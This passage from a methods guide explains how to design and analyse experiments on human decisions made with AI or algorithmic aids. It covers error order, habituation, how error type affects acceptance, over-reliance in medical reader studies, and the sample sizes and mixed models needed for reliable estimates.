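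Information about reliability may matter most at the start. Schuler found that people who knew how likely the aid's output was to be right adjusted slightly faster than people who had to learn this from feedback. A study with only 20 cases may therefore show a larger benefit from disclosing reliability than a workplace where people use the aid for months and see how their decisions turn out. Where people never learn the outcomes, the disclosed figure may be their only information about the aid's reliability.

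### Early and late errors

If the aid's four errors in 20 cases all come in the first five, its accuracy over those five cases is 20%. If the errors come in the last four cases, participants see 16 correct recommendations before the first mistake. The aid is 80% accurate overall in both orders, but participants who learn the outcomes have good reason to treat its advice differently depending on the order.

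Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite two studies in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an aid and less willing to use it later. Researchers can shuffle the cases separately for each participant so that the order of errors doesn't favour one version of a display. Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of order on any one person or show how people would behave after thousands of cases.

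To study longer use, Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of having an aid at a given moment into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in performance when someone first gets the aid, and the habituation effect is the further change from continued use. If an aid raises scores by six points on first use, but people who have grown used to it check less and lose four of those points, the total effect is two points, though a short experiment would measure close to six.

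Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect: how well people decide when they lose the aid after using it, compared with people who never had it. This matters for experiments in which the same person decides some cases with the aid and others without it. If using the aid has changed how she works, her unaided decisions no longer show how she would decide if she had never used it. The Wisconsin bail trial randomised cases in this way. An earlier analysis found no sign that advice in one case affected decisions in later ones, although the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

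In Wang and Baiocchi's proposed design, some people have the aid throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the effects, but the estimates are less precise than those from a simpler trial of the same size. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in Wang and Baiocchi's review took changes in behaviour into account.

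### Obvious errors and errors that people share

An aid can err on cases that people find hard, or on cases that almost anyone would get right. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how much this matters. They asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They then scripted aids that were equally accurate but erred on different cases. "Human-like" aids erred on the cases people most often got wrong, "anti-human-like" aids erred on the cases people most often got right, and a third kind erred at random.

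Another 596 people answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answers. The percentages in the last two rows of the table are approximate because they come from the published regression.

| | Human-like errors | Anti-human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that differed from the advice | 26% | 57% |
| Switched to the aid's answer after disagreeing | 43% | 26% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 47% | 36% |
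| Switched when the advice was wrong | 34% | 12% |

People were much better at rejecting the anti-human-like aid's errors, but they also rejected more of its good advice. They rated it as less accurate than the human-like aid, although the two were equally accurate. Final scores were slightly higher with the anti-human-like aid because it contradicted people more often when they were wrong. The difference was barely significant, and people used far less of that aid's potential.

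Many researchers script the aid's errors at random, which has two opposing effects on task performance. More of the errors fall on cases that people would get right on their own, so participants catch more of them than they would with a real aid that tends to err on the cases people find hard. But seeing errors on easy cases also makes people doubt the aid when it is right.

The effect of obvious errors is less clear in other experiments. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports ratings of an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. Participants rated the AI at about 95 when its detection was perfect and about 70 when it missed people who were barely visible. Missing someone obvious lowered the ratings further, but by much less. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex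 ones, but the average bids of 23 and 25 cents did not differ significantly. Participants in these two studies did not decide cases with the AI's advice, so the results are better evidence of people's opinion of an aid than of how many of its errors they would catch.

### Rare errors by very accurate aids

As aids improve, their errors become harder to study. With a 99% accurate aid and 20 randomly drawn cases, 82% of participants would see no wrong advice. Researchers would need about 400 cases per person to show each participant four errors. They can add errors instead, but participants who see a mistake every few cases have more reason to check the advice than people who see one a week.

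In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a system of language models had given to teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts recognised 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. About a quarter of the ratings they checked were wrong, so roughly 59% of their objections would be justified. If only 1% of the ratings were wrong and the experts behaved the same way, about 4% of their objections would be justified, and acting on all of them would do more harm than good. Experts who rarely met an error might also object less often, which would reduce false alarms but let more errors through.

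Recent medical studies of real AI errors show that doctors often accept them. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding and 76% of those where it reported one that wasn't there. They still did far better with the AI than without it. The 70% and 76% figures don't measure how often the AI misled readers, because some would have made the same mistakes alone.

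*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* gives better evidence on that point. Pathologists reviewed tissue slides with and without an AI. In 312 aided reviews of slides that showed cancer, they missed it 35 times, and in 19 of those the AI had missed it too. All 19 came from six cases, most of them with damaged or awkwardly cut tissue. Pathologists had found the cancer in four of the six when they worked without the AI, so the advice probably misled them in those four. A study without those six cases would have found none of these shared misses.

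Better aids may also lead people to put in less effort. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises an experiment on "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both had a higher-quality one. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that the gap between how well people do with an aid and how well the aid could do alone will widen as AI improves. This would follow if people kept overriding at the same rate, since nearly every override of a 99% accurate aid is a mistake. If they override less as the aid improves, as Schuler's results suggest, they will come closer to its score but catch fewer of its remaining errors.

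### From the study to the workplace

Cases in a workplace are often easier than those in a study, because nobody has selected them for difficulty. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced doctors used an AI on the children who came in. With its help, they corrected 4.1% of their diagnoses and changed 1.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, a reader study, radiologists using the language model DeepSeek-R1 corrected 20.8% of their diagnoses and changed 4.8% from right to wrong, a net gain of 16 points. The tasks and aids are too different for the setting alone to explain the gap. But an aid can correct only the mistakes that people make, so it will improve accuracy less where most cases are routine.

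Patients can also differ from those the developers trained the aid on. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a fracture detector on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones brittle and changes how they look on X-rays. In 86 instances, a majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and the majority was right in 76. A hospital that relied on a study of children with healthy bones might have told its staff to override the AI less often, which would have been bad advice for these patients.

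Staff and developers can change the aid and how people use it after a study ends. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians at the clinic operator Penda used a language model that checked their work during visits and showed a red warning for serious problems. Clinicians with the tool made about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and 7.2 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits than those without it. Penda had made the tool more reliable and then encouraged clinicians to use it. After that, 20% of visits in the group with the tool ended with a red warning still in place, compared with 40% in the group without it.

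## How many participants and cases a reliable score needs

A score of 15 out of 20 partly reflects which 20 cases the participant happened to get. On another 20 cases of the same kind, Ana might have scored 13 or 17. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation:

standard error = √[score × (1 − score) ÷ number of cases]

A score of 75% on 20 cases has a standard error of 9.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%, so Ana's true accuracy could be close to guessing or well above her aid's.

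Split scores are even less certain. Another participant might also score 15 but catch two of the aid's four errors. Her score on wrong advice is 50%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points and a confidence interval from 15% to 85%. For Carla, who caught none of the four, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong because someone who catches 40% of an aid's errors on average will still miss four in a row about 13% of the time.

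### Better aids leave fewer errors to catch

Only wrong recommendations show whether a person can catch errors, and a more accurate aid supplies fewer of them.

| Aid accuracy | Wrong recommendations in 20 cases | Standard error of a 50% score on them | Total cases needed for a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 18 points | 63 |
| 80% | 4 | 25 points | 125 |
| 90% | 2 | 35 points | 250 |
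| 95% | 1 | 50 points | 500 |

Most studies are much smaller than this. In the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the medians were 89 people and 28 decisions per person. A person who made 28 decisions, with advice on every case from an 80% accurate aid, would see five or six errors.

Cohen and colleagues used only ten law school admission questions in their experiment, and chose them so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI raised a false alarm in only four cases in one set of scans and six in the other.

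### Why 4,000 decisions are not 4,000 independent observations

Averaging over many participants helps less than the number of decisions suggests. If 200 people judge the same 20 cases, they make 4,000 decisions. An average score of 75% would have a standard error of only 0.7 points if those decisions were independent, but they all come from the same 20 cases.

They are not independent, because some people are better at the task and some cases are harder. One persuasive piece of wrong advice can mislead most of the people who see it, and asking another 100 people about the same case reveals little about other cases. A more realistic formula treats both the people and the cases as samples:

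(standard error)² = *P*² ÷ people + *C*² ÷ cases + *R*² ÷ (people × cases)

*P* is the standard deviation of people's ability, *C* is the standard deviation of the cases' difficulty, and *R* is the standard deviation of the variation that neither explains. If *P* is 10 points, *C* is 25 points and the average score is 75%, *R* is about 34 points. The standard error for 200 people and 20 cases is then 5.7 points, eight times the first estimate, and the 4,000 decisions give only as much precision as about 59 independent ones. Recruiting unlimited people would reduce the standard error only to 5.6 points, whereas using 100 people and 40 cases, which also makes 4,000 decisions, would reduce it to 4.1 points.

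Comparing two displays is more precise when both groups judge the same cases, because the difficulty of the cases largely cancels out. But a display can help on some cases and hurt on others. Suppose a new explanation raises accuracy by two points on 19 cases and lowers it by 60 points on the twentieth, where it makes a wrong recommendation sound convincing. The average falls by 1.1 points. If the researchers had left out that case, they would have reported a gain of two points.

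The next table gives the standard error of the difference between two displays, assuming that the effect of the new display varies across cases with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other figures are the same as before.

| People per group | Cases | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 80 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1.2 points |

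Quadrupling the number of cases helps more here than recruiting ten times as many people. With 20 cases, the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) would be at most about 60% for a true gain of five points, even with unlimited participants. Researchers usually aim for 80%. *Power contours* (2019) describes the same limit in experimental psychology, where the number of stimuli and the differences between them restrict power however many people take part.

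Researchers who ignore differences between cases can still draw conclusions about other people judging the same cases. Wolsiefer warns that significant results obtained this way may fail to replicate with different but comparable cases.

### A model with participants and cases

A mixed model estimates the effect of a display while allowing for differences between people and between cases. For right and wrong decisions, it can take this form:

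ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *u* + *v* + (*b*₁ + *s* + *t*) × display

*p* is the chance that a particular person decides a particular case correctly, and "display" is 0 for the old display and 1 for the new one. The logarithm on the left keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100%.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b*₀ | Starting level for a typical person and case with the old display |
| *u* | How much better or worse this person is than a typical one |
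| *v* | How much easier or harder this case is than a typical one |
| *b*₁ | Effect of the new display for a typical person and case |
| *s* | How much more or less the new display helps this person |
| *t* | How much more or less the new display helps on this case |

The researchers want to estimate *b*₁, the display's effect. The term *t* lets that effect vary from case to case, and if they leave it out, the standard error of *b*₁ is usually too small. To study discernment, they can add a term for whether the advice was right and let the display's effect differ between right and wrong advice.

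In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain a similar model for reaction times and recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. That number comes from word recognition experiments and does not apply directly to decisions with an aid. To get 40 wrong recommendations from an aid that is 80% accurate, researchers would need 200 cases.

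Brysbaert and Stevens also show that a standardised effect size depends on how many items each person sees. They reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people recognised words about 16 milliseconds faster after a closely related prompt. When the researchers averaged each person's responses, this difference was 0.19 standard deviations with 20 words and 0.87 with 420, because averaging over more words removes more noise.

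Hedges' *g*, the measure used in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, can have the same problem. With the figures assumed above, a five-point gain would give a *g* of about 0.28 if each person judged five cases and 0.47 if each judged 100. A larger *g* may therefore be due to a longer test rather than a more useful aid.

### Multi-reader multi-case studies

Radiologists have long treated both people and cases as samples. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers judge the same set of scans with each method being compared. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study with 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. The Obuchowski–Rockette method, a common analysis, lets researchers generalize to other readers and patients. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*,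 the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this study design for testing new medical technology. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) presents software that calculates how large such a study must be.

Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study than usual, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*. They recruited 61 readers from 17 countries and used scans from 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. They split the scans into six sets of 60 and gave each set to between 8 and 11 readers, so the study could include six times as many patients as any one reader had to judge.

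Each reader judged a set of 60 scans, half with the AI and half without it. At least four weeks later, the reader judged the same scans again in a new order, using the AI only for the half first judged without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.018 to 0.049 |
| Cancers detected | 94.3% | 96.8% | 1.1 to 3.9 points |
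| Other patients correctly cleared | 46.7% | 50.1% | 0.8 to 6.0 points |

The last row shows the advantage of having the same readers judge the same patients both ways. Each percentage is uncertain by more than seven points in either direction, but the difference between them is uncertain by only 2.6 points. Much of the uncertainty in each percentage comes from how strict the readers are and how hard the scans are, and these affect both percentages alike.

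The readers improved but did not match the AI alone, whose area under the curve was 0.947.

### Beating the aid by luck

In a small study, a participant with no discernment can outscore the aid by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how often this happens by treating her choices as blind draws from an urn, where each marble is a recommendation and she follows the ones she draws.

Suppose the aid is right on seven of ten cases, and a participant follows seven of its recommendations at random and overrides the other three. She beats the aid if at least two of the three she overrides are wrong. Of the 120 ways to pick three recommendations out of ten, 22 include at least two of the aid's three errors, so her chance of beating it is 18.3%. If the aid is right on 60 of 100 cases, someone who follows 95 recommendations at random has a 31.4% chance of beating it.

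The same calculation for the recurring example, with an aid that is right on 16 of 20 cases, gives these results.

| Recommendations overridden at random | Chance of beating the aid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1% |

The chance is lower with two overrides than with three because one correct override and one wrong one produce only a tie. People who follow nearly all of the AI's advice are the most likely to win by luck, since a single correct override is enough.

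These figures apply to one person. A group average is much harder to raise by luck, because most random overrides of a good aid are mistakes. But if the same recommendation looks odd to 50 people and each overrides only that one, they all score 17 or all score 15. The group then has the same 20% chance of scoring 17 as one person, and adding participants does not reduce it.

### The same people or separate groups

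Researchers can test each person with and without the aid, or give the aid to one group and withhold it from another. Testing the same people both ways removes much of the variation in ability between people. For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is typical in psychology, Brysbaert and Stevens say a study needs 51 people tested both ways or two groups of 99.

Between the two tests, people may learn the task, get tired or remember the cases. Suppose practice adds three points between the first session and the second. If everyone works unaided first, those three points look like an effect of the aid. If half the people start with the aid, practice raises the aided and unaided averages equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, all six radiologists worked unaided first and used the AI two weeks later, so practice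 or memory may account for part of their improvement. Twilt and colleagues avoided most of this problem by switching the order.

Switching the order of aided and unaided sessions doesn't remove carry-over from aided to unaided work. A radiologist who has learned from the AI what to look for may do better on later unaided cases, which makes the AI seem less useful. Studies that mix aided and unaided cases have a related problem, because people get less used to the aid than they would if they always had it.

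Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this error under simple assumptions. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and people who always have it come to follow it 20 percentage points more often than new users do, whether it is right or wrong. This habit would add 12 points to their score. Study participants who see advice on only half the cases would develop the habit half as strongly and gain six points, so a long study would understate the benefit of constant use by six points. If people instead grew tired of the aid's mistakes and began to ignore it, the study would overstate the benefit.

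Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who sees a risk score in only some cases. To treat defendants consistently, the judge may ignore the score even when it is available. The judge may also follow it less after seeing many high-risk warnings or many errors. In each model, the advice in one case affects decisions in the next, so the cases are not independent even if researchers assigned the advice at random.

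Using separate groups for aided and unaided work avoids carry-over from aided to unaided work, but it requires more people, and with few participants one group may happen to be better at the task. Of the 189 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review that randomised individual people, 124 used separate groups and 65 tested the same people under both conditions. Separate groups suit aids that teach people something lasting. When specialists are scarce, testing the same people with and without the aid is suitable, provided that the order varies and enough time passes between sessions.

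### When a study finds no significant difference

A statistically non-significant result may mean that the aid has little effect, or that the study was too small to detect its effect. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. In the breast ultrasound study, average accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9% with the AI. The researchers reported no significant difference, but their interval for the change runs from −2.4 to 11.9 points. Their p-value of 0.061 implies a narrower interval, from about −0.2 to 9.8 points. Both intervals are compatible with almost no change and with a large improvement.

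A small prostate study may have the same limitation. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six readers judged scans from 100 patients, 26 of whom had significant cancer. The area under the curve was 0.87 with a commercial AI and 0.86 without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.734). That p-value implies a standard error of very roughly 0.03 for the difference, so a true gain as large as the 0.034 that Twilt and colleagues found would fit these data. The AI in this study was also a different system from theirs and may have been less helpful.

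To show that two displays are about equally good, researchers can decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as anything under two points. They can then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2 points. A study with 20 cases will rarely pass this test.

Even a precise estimate of no change in the total score can hide two effects that cancel out, as in the income experiment. The ultrasound AI was wrong on 33 of the 258 cases, and these can be analyzed separately using the published counts.

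| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (225 cases) | 84% | 91% |
| AI wrong (33 cases) | 45% | 36% |
| All cases | 79% | 84% |

The radiologists did better where the AI was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. Practice between the sessions could explain some of the improvement, but would not normally make them worse on the cases the AI got wrong. If the AI had been wrong on about 43% of the cases and the radiologists had responded the same way, the gains and losses would have cancelled out in their total score.
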